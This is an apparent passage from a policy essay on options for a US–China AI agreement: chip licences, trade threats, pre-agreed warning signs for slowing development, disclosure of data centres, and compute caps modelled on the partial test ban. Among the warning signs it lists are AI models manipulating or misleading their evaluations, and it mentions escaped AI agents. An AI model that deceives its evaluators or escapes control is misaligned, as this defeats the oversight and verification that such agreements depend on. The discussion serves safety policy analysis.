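Recent sales also suggest that an offer of chips is worth less to Beijing than Americans assume. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider licences to sell Nvidia's H200, a fairly advanced chip, to China in return for 25% of the revenue. Esposito and Sergi (2026) reported in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million, but that their government intended to approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances, to protect China's own chip industry. Washington had attached conditions about testing, volume and money but none about AI safety, even though chips are one of its main bargaining tools.

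Better chips or chipmaking machines might tempt Beijing more, but they have become harder for an American president to offer. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in the autumn after a scandal over his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy whose company had been under investigation for chip smuggling. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicted that Congress would add further export controls to the annual defence bill. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) described a middle course as more likely than either making deals over the controls or enforcing them strictly. China could then get some of the chips without promising anything in return.

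### Threatening to throttle trade

Pressure is another way to change China's calculation. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It says the United States should be ready to restrict trade to encourage a deal that binds both countries.

Losing trade could be the penalty for defecting that a prisoner's dilemma requires. It would also give the United States leverage over China other than a race that might end badly for both countries. Salib's starting point also accounts for China's main objection, unlike Amodei's goal of preserving the American lead.

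China can restrict trade too, which weakens the threat. It supplies most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for missiles, drones and many other products. When Trump raised tariffs in 2025, Beijing restricted these exports and he backed down. In NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out that American data centres also depend on many Chinese components. Beijing would have good reason to doubt that Washington would carry out the threat, especially since the two presidents have spent much of 2026 protecting their trade truce.

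Trade restrictions might work better for enforcing an agreement than for pressuring a country into one. The US and China can each hurt the other's economy, so either could punish a breach without attacking a data centre or restarting the AI race. But each would need to know when a breach had happened and when it had ended. If inspectors could not tell whether China had stopped a forbidden project, Washington would have to keep its restrictions in place indefinitely or lift them based only on China's promise.

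### Agreeing when to brake

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposed that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, and on which development work would slow or stop when the signs appeared, to avoid bargaining over speed. Her examples of warning signs include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models trying to manipulate their evaluations, sudden progress towards biological or hacking abilities, and unusual jumps in compute. She accepted that perfect verification was impossible. Inspectors would need to make cheating likely enough to be noticed, and damaging enough to the cheater, that keeping the agreement was in each country's interest.

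Wagman used to chair a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering whose members include the United States and China. The body publicly lists countries that fall short of its standards, which makes banks wary of them. This has worked without much trust among the members. But it works best against small countries that need foreign banks, and the United States and China would be harder to shame.

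Her pact should appeal to China more than an immediate freeze, because American companies are ahead and would reach the warning signs first. If they stopped there, a Chinese developer three to seven months behind could keep going until it reached the same point. The United States would then lose its lead, which Trump has said he will not allow. Once the countries were level, each would also have less time to respond if the other cheated.

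Some of the signs are easier to see than others. Satellites and sales records can reveal a large increase in compute, but only somebody inside a company can see how much of its research AI agents do or whether a model tried to mislead its evaluators. The company that notices such a sign would also have to slow down, so it would be tempted to decide that the evidence was not yet clear. Wagman's pact could work without trust, but it would still need inspectors inside the laboratories to check for several of its most important signs.

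### Starting with what each side can see

Other proposals would postpone the bargain. In The Korea Times, Catherine Thorbecke argued that the talks should aim only to show each country what the other fears and how it is addressing those fears. Otherwise, each might assume the worst and use that as an excuse to race. She wanted to keep tariffs and chips out of the discussion, and MacCarthy and Schonander would also leave out export controls and disputes over open models.

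Discussing AI safety separately from export controls could prevent a repeat of the 2024 Geneva talks. But this suits Washington better than Beijing because the controls would stay in force during the talks, so it is more likely to lead to dialogue than to an agreed limit on models.

The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) starts similarly but aims for more. It proposes that the two governments first define the most urgent safety concerns, share AI research and explore what else they could produce together. It also calls for officials to treat pacing as a possible result, and argues that this requires shared self-interest rather than trust. Thorbecke would have counted better mutual understanding as a success in itself.

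Under either plan, a government would learn little about whether its rival was about to build something dangerous. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggested a more specific exchange, in which each country would disclose the locations of its main AI data centres and give updates on what its unreleased models could do. Governments could check the locations against their own satellite images and get some evidence of each other's honesty before any limit depended on it. The updates would be harder to confirm, and a country that was ahead might prefer not to give them.

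Officials can also share too much. Singer wanted them to compare how they organise red teams, which attack a model to find its faults, but not to share the methods they use to make models reveal sensitive data or the specialised biological knowledge that goes into some models. He recommended involving the developers, who know best which details are dangerous or commercially valuable.

### Rules that need little checking

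A standard needs little verification when a country benefits from keeping it whatever its rival does. China is safer if its companies test whether their models can help a terrorist make a virus, even if American companies skip the test. The United States gains from a deadline for reporting incidents to its own officials, even if China has none. Neither government would need to send inspectors abroad to adopt common test methods, require developers to test before release, or warn the other about escaped AI agents.

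A limit on compute or research gives each country a reason to cheat and to hide it. Each government therefore needs to be able to find the other's breaches within months. The smaller the forbidden activity, the more places inspectors have to search and the more private work they have to see.

Rivals have sometimes agreed to limit only what they could check. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within nine months of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The ban covered tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, because the two sides could not agree on inspections. An AI treaty could likewise begin with a cap of about 10²⁷ operations, since a computation that large would require a data centre big enough for satellites to find. Companies could still automate their research below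 the cap, just as both superpowers continued to test bombs underground.
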